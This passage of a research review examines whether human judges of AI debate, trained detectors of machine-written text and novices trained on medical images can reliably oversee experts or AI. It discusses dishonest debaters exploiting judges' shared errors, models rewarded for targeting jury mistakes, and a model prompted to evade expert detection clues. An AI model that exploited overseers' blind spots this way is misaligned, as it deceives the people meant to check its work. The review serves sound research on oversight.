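The main debate group improved by 16 points (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), while consultancy made no real difference. The debate group had started unusually low, though, and guessing again would tend to bring its score back towards 50%. This can't explain the whole gain, because judges who were simply guessing again would have switched answers at about the same rate whether they had been right or wrong. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 35% switched, compared with 11% of the 38 who were right. In consultancy the rates were similar, at 41% for the wrong judges and 44% for the right ones.

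An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor. Tossing a coin 92 times would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Across all three debate groups, which had 324 judges in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it, and the second figure is clearly better than chance. The benefit of reading a debate is therefore probably closer to ten percentage points than to sixteen.

Judges who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, while those who began with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself after correction. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without making judges more accurate. Confidence was more informative after a debate. Of the judges who were at least 75% sure, 74% were right, compared with 94% in Khan's debates.

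The debates helped AI judges less. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, and most of the others barely changed or got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already. If so, the human judges improved by learning things that should also help them with the next question.

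### Does a correction carry over?

A judge who reaches the right verdict on supersonic policy may have learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed, or may have just sided with the debater they found more convincing on this one question. If they learned the fact, they are better prepared for related questions, and judges would then learn from debates as well as reach verdicts. Otherwise, they need a new debate every time and are as easy to mislead as before.

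Carro and colleagues tried to tell these apart with another 89 people, who answered one specific question before the debate and a different one on the same topic afterwards. For example, after reading about American policy in the 1970s, a judge might be asked whether a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges got 50.56% of the first questions right and 58.43% of the second. The paper's introduction states that the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics, but it gives p = 1.0 for this.

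The p-value of 1.0 is not evidence that anything carried over, but it doesn't show that nothing did. Because the two questions were different, the researchers tested whether 52 right answers out of 89 was better than guessing. Before correction, the p-value was about 0.14. The Holm correction, which raises p-values when a study runs many tests and caps them at 1, brought it to 1.0. The 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

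The paper's second argument is that judges did about equally well whether they answered the question they had read about (57.6%) or a related one (58.4%). But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in favour of the related question to 13 points in favour of the original one, so the data can't rule out a 13-point loss, which would erase most of the original gain. Carro and colleagues conclude cautiously that the benefits "appeared to transfer", but even that is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports.

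The experiment should also compare people's accuracy on the second question with that of a control group, rather than with guessing, to show whether the debate improves their answers. The control group would answer the same question after reading a debate on an unrelated topic. If the two groups' true accuracy rates were 50.6% and 58.4%, each group would need about 620 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

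Judges who started with the false general belief got 31% of the first questions right and 48% of the second, while those who started with the true belief went from 73% to 71%. If the debate had taught everyone in the first group that supersonic airliners existed, their accuracy should have ended up close to the other group's 71%. Instead, it ended up about where guessing would have put it. The debate may have shaken their old belief without replacing it, or some of them may have learned the fact while the rest were unmoved, but average accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities.

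Even a clear positive result would only have shown that people learned something about aviation. This experiment couldn't measure whether they became better judges of debates, because nobody judged more than one.

### Judges with strong opinions

Most participants had probably never thought about mirror molecules. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had firm views, COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims drawn from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources they could cite, and judges could question the debaters. Each judge did several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

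| Judges' prior view | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The 15.2% gain reported in the paper's abstract for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy with debate and with consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy. The corresponding gap for sceptics is 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

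When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave in about half the time (60% of the time among mainstream judges). Always saying 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The judges' confidence scored 0.335 after a consultancy, which is worse, and 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better.

The two groups' opinions about COVID-19 made little difference to their starting accuracy, which differed by no more than about four points in both conditions. Someone who believes masks work can still be wrong about how well a homemade cloth mask compares with a surgical one. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their false answers to fit the false general belief, so the debate judges who held it started 42 points behind the others. This makes their study a better test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. Rahman and colleagues show that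 debate can help people with strong opinions about a subject, even if those opinions don't cause their mistakes about a particular claim.

The gains in the two studies are similar, at roughly seven and ten points, even though Rahman's debaters had sources to cite and Carro's did not. Both are much smaller than the 28-point gain in Khan's hidden-text debates, perhaps partly because the judges in these two studies had no verified quotes to rely on.

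### Non-programmers and code

Researchers at New York University had earlier tried a wider gap in expertise, using models from early 2024. Their judges, who had no programming experience, saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. In both debate and consultancy, the judge could question the models and use a search engine. If people who know nothing about programming could become accurate this way, that would be some evidence that human experts could supervise an AI that understands things no expert does.

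The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. Each pilot had five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan's experiment. The first pilot used fairly easy problems, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. The second used job-interview problems, with Claude 3 Opus as the debater.

The researchers stopped because the models debated poorly, not because of the judges. On the easy problems, the models could not argue competently for a wrong answer, and on the harder ones they made too many mistakes on either side. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers had to remove every request to mislead the judge. In the second pilot, they gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps so that it could cite specific false values for the variables, but this helped only slightly.

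Judges did well even with a single consultant who might be arguing for the wrong output. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was invalid, because if a lone dishonest adviser can't fool a non-programmer, there is no problem for debate to solve. They therefore didn't count the pilots as evidence against debate. Carro's experiment is a fairer test by this standard, because its judges were right 49% of the time after a consultancy, about what they would have scored by always believing a consultant who lies half the time.

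The judges in the pilots hardly used the search engine and visited fewer than one site per session on average. They could have asked both models what to look up. But as Recchia's freelancers showed, searching doesn't help much if it mostly makes people more confident in what they have just read.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post, Elasky and colleagues returned to checkable fields, using AI judges for debates about code and logic. When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The post recommends checking, before relying on debate, that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge verifies what the critic points out instead of taking its word for it. The second condition is demanding for non-programmers, who can check a sum once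 someone has pointed to it but may not know whether the program ever reaches that line. A right verdict also doesn't prove that the judge understood the flaw.

### Juries

If single judges are only slightly better than chance, a group may do better. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make the theoretical case for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk. People with different backgrounds might make different mistakes, so a trick that works on one juror might fail on the others.

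The arithmetic is simple when the judges' mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = 3p² − 2p³

Carro's debate judges were right 58.6% of the time. If three such judges made their errors independently, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, very close to the calculated 62.8%. When more confident judges got more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements are significant (p = 0.028).

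Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method tried with human judges, but it beat simple voting by just two groups out of 72. It had the same lead before the debate, so the weighting did not add to the gain in accuracy from the debate. In the groups that talked the question over with other people, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

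By the same formula, a larger jury is less accurate when each member is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 42.5% of the time and a majority of seven only 39%. Something like this happened in Carro's data. A simple vote after the debate was right 83% of the time when most of the group had started with the true general belief, but 42% of the time when most had started with the false one. Adding more jurors with the same false belief would probably have made the vote less accurate.

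Panels of AI judges are an extreme case of the problem, because copies of one model share almost all of their weaknesses. Carro and colleagues instructed most members of a panel to hold the same false belief, and found that voting preserved the error and that seven copies did no better than three. But when the seven judges came from a mix of five models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

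Human jurors differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but they also share weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 participants in which presentation alone shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points. A jury offers little protection if the same presentation sways most of its members the same way.

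Carro's debaters also had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. A model trained on a jury's verdicts, however, would be rewarded for finding claims on which the jurors share a mistake. A jury that does well on average questions could still fail badly on such claims, and Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard this worst case as crucial.

Another approach is to design a debate that can tolerate some shared errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her and may tamper with some of the human answers she relies on. If her case survives, it can't have depended on people being right about a few particular questions. But the assumption has to hold for the questions people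 actually answer. On questions like Carro's, where 41% of judges were still wrong after reading a debate, ε would be far from small.

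## Brief training and long practice in recognising machine-written text

None of the debate experiments compared trained judges with untrained ones, but researchers have made that comparison for the task of telling machine-written text from human writing. The experimenter knows where each passage came from, so the correct answer does not depend on an expert's opinion. Untrained readers see the whole passage but can't tell the difference, and practice with feedback should help most with this kind of difficulty.

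### A few minutes of training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each five passages of a little over 100 words. The passages were stories, local news or recipes, some written by people and others by GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3. Readers rated each passage on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. They identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. The GPT-3 passages were therefore hard as a group, though Clark and colleagues did not sort individual passages by difficulty.

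Another 1,170 people were each trained with instructions, examples or comparisons, and made 5,850 judgments on the same GPT-3 and human passages. The instructions were to look for repetition and factual mistakes, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. In the examples training, readers guessed the source of three practice passages, and after each guess saw the answer with a short explanation of the clues. In the comparisons training, each example was paired with a second passage that began from the same prompt, and readers had to pick the machine-written one.

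| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | All | Machine passages caught | Human passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 45% |

The last two columns follow from the published figures if half of the passages were machine-written. Only the examples made a statistically significant difference overall (p < 0.003), and the effect was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. It was not significant for stories, news or recipes on their own. Accuracy on stories improved most, by nearly nine points, perhaps because the examples corrected the belief that machines can't be creative. Each group made about 1,950 judgments, so the two-point gap between examples and comparisons could easily be chance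 and is no reason to prefer one over the other.

The methods differ more in the last two columns. After the examples, readers caught 14 points more of the machine passages and wrongly flagged about four points more of the human ones, so they became somewhat better at telling the two apart (d′ rose from about zero to 0.27). After the comparisons, they caught just as many machine passages but flagged ten points more of the human ones. Most of that change occurred because readers were more willing to say "machine". Untrained readers had called nearly two-thirds of the passages human.

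The training seems to have taken about three minutes, since Clark and colleagues aimed to pay $10 an hour and added 50 cents for the examples. A five-point gain is decent for so little training, but readers were still wrong 45% of the time. They also became more confident, choosing one of the two "definitely" ratings for 65% of passages after the examples, compared with 50% without training.

Clark and colleagues also sorted 150 of the untrained readers' explanations by type, and another 150 from readers who had seen the examples. Reasons about form, such as spelling or tone, fell from 47% to 33%, while reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%. This shift was in the right direction, because GPT-3 wrote fluently and its mistakes were more often factual. But readers still didn't know what to conclude from the content, and their agreement stayed close to chance. Untrained readers had cited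 formality, spelling mistakes and clarity both as signs of a human author and as signs of a machine. One of them thought a GPT-3 story must be by a human because no machine could have described a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

### Readers who edit machine text for a living

The readers in a later study did far better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used non-fiction articles, most of them 600 to 900 words long. Half came from eight American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to the same headlines. Readers earned $2 an article for saying whether a person or a model wrote it and explaining why in a paragraph, and they got no feedback.

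In a pilot, four of five readers did little better than chance, catching 57% of the machine articles but also flagging about half of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was nearly perfect. Russell and colleagues therefore recruited ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and used language models heavily. Five of the ten passed a short test of five articles, each of which at least three pilot readers had misjudged. Four of those five then judged at least 90% of the full set of sixty correctly. They and the best pilot reader formed a panel of five, who were called experts because of their accuracy rather than any qualification.

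| Author of the machine articles | Caught by the average expert | Human articles wrongly flagged | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 60 of 60 right |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 60 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 59 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 74% | 7% | 60 of 60 |

Russell and colleagues used the articles in the first row to choose the panel, so only the other four rows test it on new articles. On those 240 articles, the experts averaged about 90% accuracy, with individual scores from 76% to 97%. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote was wrong only once, on an article by o1-pro. If five people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority should be wrong on just under 1% of articles, or two to three in 300. Voting gave Carro's debate judges only a few extra points, but it is very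 effective when each voter is already this accurate.

The experts also noticed different things, which helped. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they distrusted articles in which everyone quoted talks the same way. One expert paid attention to names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone called Emily or Sarah. The unsuccessful pilot readers had looked at vocabulary too, but they took any fancy word as a sign of machine writing. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true.

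For the last set of articles, Russell and colleagues paid the experts $45 each to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Four of the five experts still caught at least 26 of the 30 machine articles. The fifth, who had only just qualified for the panel with 54 right out of 60, caught none. This expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both freely. Another expert, who relied heavily on the words ChatGPT overuses, caught 80% of Claude's articles but also flagged 30% of the human ones. So for most of the panel, skill acquired mainly on ChatGPT transferred to Claude and to the newer o1-pro, but relying on one favourite clue was risky. Training a model against the experts' verdicts would be a much stronger attack than a single prompt.

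Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to do the experts' job. With the guidebook it caught 76% of the machine articles, up from 71% without it, but it also wrongly flagged slightly more of the human ones. It caught only one of the 30 articles that o1-pro had written to sound human, even with the guidebook. Perhaps a written list can't capture the experts' skill, or perhaps GPT-4o was bad at applying one. Russell and colleagues could easily have tested whether the skill can be taught in words by giving the guidebook to the four unsuccessful pilot readers, but they did not.

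### Practice, talent or feedback

The two experiments differed in more than their readers. Clark's participants earned about 25 cents a passage, while Russell's spent five to eight minutes on each article, and GPT-3 may not have had the recognisable style of later chatbots. But these differences don't explain why Russell's own pilot readers did so badly, since they had the same articles and pay as the experts.

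Russell and colleagues plausibly attribute the experts' success to experience. The experts received no feedback during the study, but an editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that a machine wrote it, so a year or two of such work could amount to thousands of labelled examples. Frequent use alone was not enough. One of the unsuccessful pilot readers used language models every day, but worked in finance and operations and did not use them for writing.

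Selection must account for some of the 90%. Only four of the ten heavy users qualified, compared with none of the four pilot readers who did not write with AI. With groups this small, a split like this would occur about one time in five even if heavy use made no difference. Five of the six heavy users who failed, though, had seen only five articles, all of them hard, and some may have been quite good at the task. Choosing the best readers made sense because Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, but we can't tell from their results how well a typical heavy user would do, or how many people could reach the panel's level with practice.

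Expertise in a field doesn't seem to make up for inexperience with machine-written text. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), reports that eight spine surgeons and trainees could not tell which applicants' personal statements AI had written, and that 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. Untrained readers also struggle with newer models. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl tested 1,054 people on news from six language models, and the participants could not reliably distinguish it from human writing. People who rated their own expertise higher were more accurate (r = 0.35), but self-rated expertise accounted for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy fell after about thirty judgments, but participants averaged just over two each, so few of them can have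 made that many.

Feedback is easier to assign at random than years of practice. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. They told a randomly chosen group the answer after each pair. Each person judged 17 pairs, according to the study's preprint, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial, which would more than double them by the end. The other group did not improve.

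Much of this learning may have come from dropping a false belief. Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened that assumption. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, which suggests that they could tell the passages apart but mistook which was human. A few corrections could quickly make such a person a good judge. Without feedback, participants were also wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain, and feedback largely corrected this.

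These readers gained ten points in one sitting, about twice the gain from Clark's examples, but they had 17 rounds of feedback instead of three, and two passages side by side are easier to judge than one. Milička and colleagues gave feedback until the end, so their results can't show whether the skill would last without it or work on another model's writing. They also found that how often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy, which counts against the idea that exposure alone is enough. But they didn't ask how much of that use was editing, the kind of practice that Russell's experts had.

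An experiment to separate the effect of long practice from talent would need to recruit people who have never written with AI, randomly assign half of them to edit machine drafts for several weeks, and then give everyone the same test. Neither Clark's experiment nor Russell's did anything like this. Until someone does, the safest reading is that a short period of feedback modestly improves ordinary readers' accuracy, and that some people with long experience are far more accurate than ordinary readers who have had that feedback.

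The tests also offered readers only two answers, whereas many documents are now partly human and partly machine. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025) used five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. People correctly identified 10% of the fully AI-generated texts and 17% of the fully human ones, when guessing would have given 20%. They may have avoided the extreme categories, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reader who can tell fully human from fully AI-generated text can also judge mixtures.

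Human readers may soon be unnecessary for plain detection. In 2025, Russell's panel easily outperformed GPT-4o and o1, and only the commercial detector Pangram came close to its majority vote. The experts' 90% figure is for the models of 2024. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, in a test on 36,427 documents, the best general-purpose models now rival detectors like Pangram when simply asked who wrote a text.

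### Worked examples and correct labels

The feedback in Milička's experiment consisted only of the correct answer, which gives little information when there are two options. Readers who guessed wrong learned that they had misjudged the passage, but not which feature should have changed their minds. If a reader guessed right for a bad reason, the feedback may have strengthened their belief in that reason. An explanation can identify the feature that mattered, and a worked example can show each step towards the answer.

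*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of training Mechanical Turk workers to answer questions that take a series of web searches. Untrained workers got about half of these questions right. The study did not divide the questions into easy and hard. Each kind of training used the same two questions, and the test used five others.

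| Training | Test answers right | Workers who finished everything | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | – |
| Answer two questions, no feedback | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Answer two questions, then see an expert's solution to each | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Read an expert's solutions to two questions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Check other workers' solutions to two questions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

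Reading the expert's solutions raised accuracy most and cost least. Surprisingly, workers who tried the questions before seeing the same solutions gained only three points. Doroudi and colleagues compared each method only with no training, but among workers who finished, the nine-point gap between these two groups is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Different dropout rates could have contributed. The long training drove many people away, although those who stayed were presumably more determined.

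Doroudi and colleagues suggest that trying a question first changed what workers looked for in the solution. Many questions had a tempting wrong answer that was only an intermediate step, such as the title of a story when the question asked for something else. Workers who had tried first made this mistake least often on the test, presumably because they had made it in training. But they may have read the solution only to see where they went wrong, and so missed the search strategy. On the one test question without such a wrong answer, they scored 26%, compared with 43% for workers with no training.

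The example group may have learned how much effort the task takes as well as how to do it. They spent over a minute longer on each test question than untrained workers and wrote longer notes. In a survey, they rated the training higher for helping them understand what the task required than for improving their general search skills. More careful work benefits a company that hires judges, but it won't help with questions that judges get wrong for reasons other than carelessness.

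In Clark's example training, readers guessed first and saw the explanation afterwards, the same order as in Doroudi's less successful method. Letting them study annotated passages before guessing might have worked better. Feedback may still be the better choice when people begin with a false belief, as Milička's readers did, since they can't learn from a well-chosen example alone that their own rule is wrong. The web-search results don't establish whether examples or feedback work better for judging text, where there is much less method to copy.

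Expert solutions are not always available, and the strict version of sandwiching rules them out. In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues had workers check one short and one long solution by other workers. These workers scored 59% on the test, the same as a new group who read the expert's solutions. A subgroup of 34, whose two solutions were both fairly detailed, scored 69%, though the researchers chose this subgroup after the experiment. In the first experiment, longer solutions had been associated with better later results, and whether a solution reached the right answer had made no clear difference. These findings are encouraging for training judges without experts, but the task was web search, where people can often confirm an answer once they have found it. Where nobody can confirm the answer, workers might pass on a shared mistake.

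## Medical images read by trained non-specialists

Medical scans, like machine-written passages, can look alike to a beginner and different to a specialist. Machine-written text changes style with every new model, but a fatty liver looks the same on ultrasound from year to year. This stability makes scans a good test of how far practice with feedback can take untrained people.

### Practice without a rule

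Perceptual learning is getting better, through practice, at detecting things or telling them apart. In the usual exercise, a person looks at an image, chooses a diagnosis and sees the right answer, with no explanation needed, then repeats this with new images, often several hundred times. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, describe the process as selection, in which people come to give more weight to features that help sort the images correctly and less to the others. The same seems to happen with sounds. *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information* reports a similar shift of attention in people who learned to identify invented aliens by their sounds and could then identify examples they had not heard before.

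People who learn this way often can't say what they are looking for. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares this with telling men's faces from women's, which most people do at a glance. The cues include the distances between points on the face and the contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin. Each cue is unreliable by itself, and most people would struggle to list them.

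Explicit rules sometimes work badly. Doctors learn to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by five signs: an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter over six millimetres and a changing appearance. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports that courses built on these signs have largely failed to improve diagnosis. Harmless moles can also be large, asymmetrical and multicoloured, and early melanomas don't always show the signs.

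Jacoby and Kellman wanted to know whether practice changes how lesions look or only what people call them. They showed psychology students pairs of skin lesions from ten diagnostic categories, such as warts and nodular melanoma, and asked how similar each pair looked. The students then did 500 training trials over two sessions and rated the same pairs again. Training changed the ratings, which Jacoby and Kellman interpret as a change in perception. Few students can have memorised the pictures, since each appeared less than twice on average.

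The students also took a short test on new images before and after training. Of the 34 who passed the attention checks, only three failed to improve by at least 30%. Jacoby and Kellman removed those three from the analysis, so their main results describe people who had learned successfully. Dropouts can also skew results toward successful learners. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, a study of cancer patterns in mammograms, four people quit partway through, all while performing below the required level. The researchers say they don't know whether everyone can learn the task.

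### Grading fatty livers

*Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023) describes an encouraging study by Chen in which people with no medical training learned to spot hip fractures on X-rays. After two sessions they were about 90% accurate, compared with 94% for radiologists and radiology residents. The trainees took no test beforehand, but untrained people in two similar experiments had scored 55.9%, not far above chance.

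Marris and colleagues chose a harder task, grading how fatty a liver is from ultrasound images on a scale from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe). Each item combined four views of one liver. There was no objective measure of severity, so the standard was the average grade from five radiologists, two of whom were still in training. The five graded 505 livers independently, and the researchers discarded 119 on which at least one radiologist's grade was more than one point from the average.

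Participants read brief instructions with some sample images, graded 50 livers without feedback, trained, and then graded 50 others. None of these 100 livers appeared in training. In the first experiment, 90 people trained by grading livers one at a time and saw the correct grade after each. In the second, 71 people trained on pairs of livers shown side by side. They were told the two grades and had to say which liver had which. The pairs became more alike as people improved. In the third, 200 people had a single, shorter session.

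| Group | Training trials | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One liver at a time | 400 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Two livers compared | 400 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Single session (four versions) | 90 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| Experts | – | – | 0.75 |

The error is the average distance from the panel's grade. All but the last two figures in the final column are approximate because they come from published differences between groups and tests. The first group closed about 60% of the gap between its starting point and the experts, and the others closed about 30%.

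The progress looks less impressive given how unevenly the grades were spread. Two-fifths of the livers were grade 2, and someone who always answered 2 would be wrong by about 1.42 grades on average, which is better than the comparison group did after 400 trials. Only the group that graded livers one at a time clearly beat this score. Marris and colleagues note that part of this group's improvement may have come from learning how common each grade was, since the proportions were the same in training and in the test. But giving every liver the same grade never produces an average error below 1.42, so people who reached 1.20 must also have been telling some livers apart.

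The comparison group had probably learned more than its test score shows. By the end of each session, its members were typically comparing livers only two grades apart. The exercise became harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which tends to keep people right roughly 70% of the time. They could see which of two livers was fattier, but had never practised putting a number on one. Average error mixes these two abilities, much as accuracy mixes discrimination with response bias. A judge trained by choosing the better of two answers might likewise be poor at saying whether a single answer is good enough.

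Most of the learning happened early. In the first group, the average error over the last 20 trials of each session fell from 1.36 to 1.16, 1.11 and then 1.07. If people had kept improving by 0.04 a session, as they did in the last one, they would have needed eight more sessions to reach the experts' 0.75, and the improvements were already shrinking. Marris and colleagues suggest that much longer training might still work, because radiologists spend years looking at examples.

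The comparison with experts also favors the novices. Marris and colleagues measured each expert against the average of the other four on all 505 livers, including the 119 they had discarded because the experts disagreed. The novices saw only livers on which the experts had more or less agreed. The experts' own error on those livers was lower than 0.75, although that figure understates their error because the livers were selected for the experts' agreement.

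### Explaining the difference in words

Marris's third experiment tested whether explanations help. The radiologists had named three features they looked for: how bright the background tissue is, how bright the lines around the blood vessels are, and whether the lower part of the liver is darker than the upper part. One group of participants saw these features circled and described in plain language after every answer. A second group learned them one at a time, starting with a simple choice between normal and not normal. A third group got both kinds of help, and a fourth got only the correct grade.

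Neither the annotations (p = 0.454) nor the steps (p = 0.809) made a significant difference. Each version had about 50 people and only 90 training trials, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, the experts' written clues made little difference, as was the case with Russell's guidebook for GPT-4o.

Annotations have worked in other tasks. Chen's feedback included arrows pointing to the fracture, and Marris and colleagues cite an experiment on appendicitis in which novices stayed further behind experts with written corrections alone than with more detailed feedback. Both tasks had one place to look, so it helped to know where it was. A fatty liver has no single place to look, and its features vary by degree and may be informative only in combination.

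The radiologists may also have left out much of what they do. When Marris and colleagues questioned them further, the radiologists turned out to be reasoning from how ultrasound works and how fat changes the structure of a liver. An expert might first notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's gain (its amplification) too high, and then interpret the other features differently. Whether a feature mattered, and what it meant, depended on the image. A novice who has learned only that bright tissue usually means fat cannot correct for the gain. Some of the gap between novices and experts therefore came from a lack of background knowledge, which also stops laypeople on GPQA, and it is doubtful that more practice with images alone could close that part of the gap.

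Explanations might do more for people who already have some of that knowledge. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) worked with ten certified eye-care professionals, whom they call generalists. The generalists had less training in the retina than the specialists who supplied the labels. They judged photographs of the back of the eye for four diseases that are easy to confuse.

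The labels came from three retina specialists, who had each examined 499 photographs alone. They agreed on 329. For the other 170, they took turns reviewing the image, writing down their reasons and changing their labels if persuaded, until all three agreed or had reviewed it five times each. Schaekermann and colleagues used only photographs from these 170. Specialists had therefore disagreed at first about every item, which is a stricter test of difficulty than whether untrained people get it wrong.

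The researchers grouped the photographs into 36 pairs. Both photographs in a pair had caused disagreement for the same reason and ended up with the same labels. One went into training and the other into the test, so anyone who understood the training case had a good chance of applying that understanding in the test. After the training cases, both groups of generalists saw which of their answers were wrong, and one group also saw the specialists' written discussion of each case.

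| | Errors marked | Errors marked, with discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that they understood the right answer | 17.5% of cases | 49.1% of cases |
| Would change how they grade | 40.8% of cases | 55.3% of cases |
| Accuracy on retinal artery occlusion, training to test | +1.7 points | +10.6 points |

The discussions helped the generalists feel that they understood, but did much less to improve their accuracy. On retinal artery occlusion, a blockage in the eye's blood supply, the group that read the discussions improved from 83% accuracy in training to 93% in the test. On the other three diseases, the group's accuracy stayed at its training levels of 61%, 64% and 83%.

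Ten people are too few to settle whether even the one improvement, about four more correct answers per person, was real. With four diseases, there is about a 19% chance that at least one difference will pass the usual 5% test when nothing has changed, if the four results are independent (1 − 0.95⁴). The statistical test compared pairs of photographs rather than people, so the result takes little account of how much the generalists differed. In groups of about five, one quick learner could have produced much of the improvement. The experiment lasted only about a week and had no later test. Schaekermann and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and missing follow-up, and they balanced the two groups for training and experience, which helps somewhat.

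Some of the generalists' comments suggest that they had seen the feature but used a different threshold from the specialists. One had noticed slight damage from high blood pressure and, following the guidelines, marked the disease as present, but planned to be more conservative in future. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doctors tend to put cases in the same order of severity but disagree about where disease begins. Feedback can bring two people's thresholds together by changing their response bias, without improving their ability to discriminate between cases. That is still useful if the aim is consistent labels.

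On the test photographs, the generalists who had read the discussions were less confident than before and found the cases harder, and both changes were larger than in the other group. Schaekermann and colleagues had predicted the opposite. One of their explanations is that the discussions showed how contentious the cases were. Knowing this is useful to judges who are right only 61% of the time, and a judge who can tell which cases are doubtful can pass them to a specialist. Clark's readers of machine-written text and Recchia's freelancers, none of whom had watched experts argue, had both become more confident without good reason.

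### Easy images and hard ones

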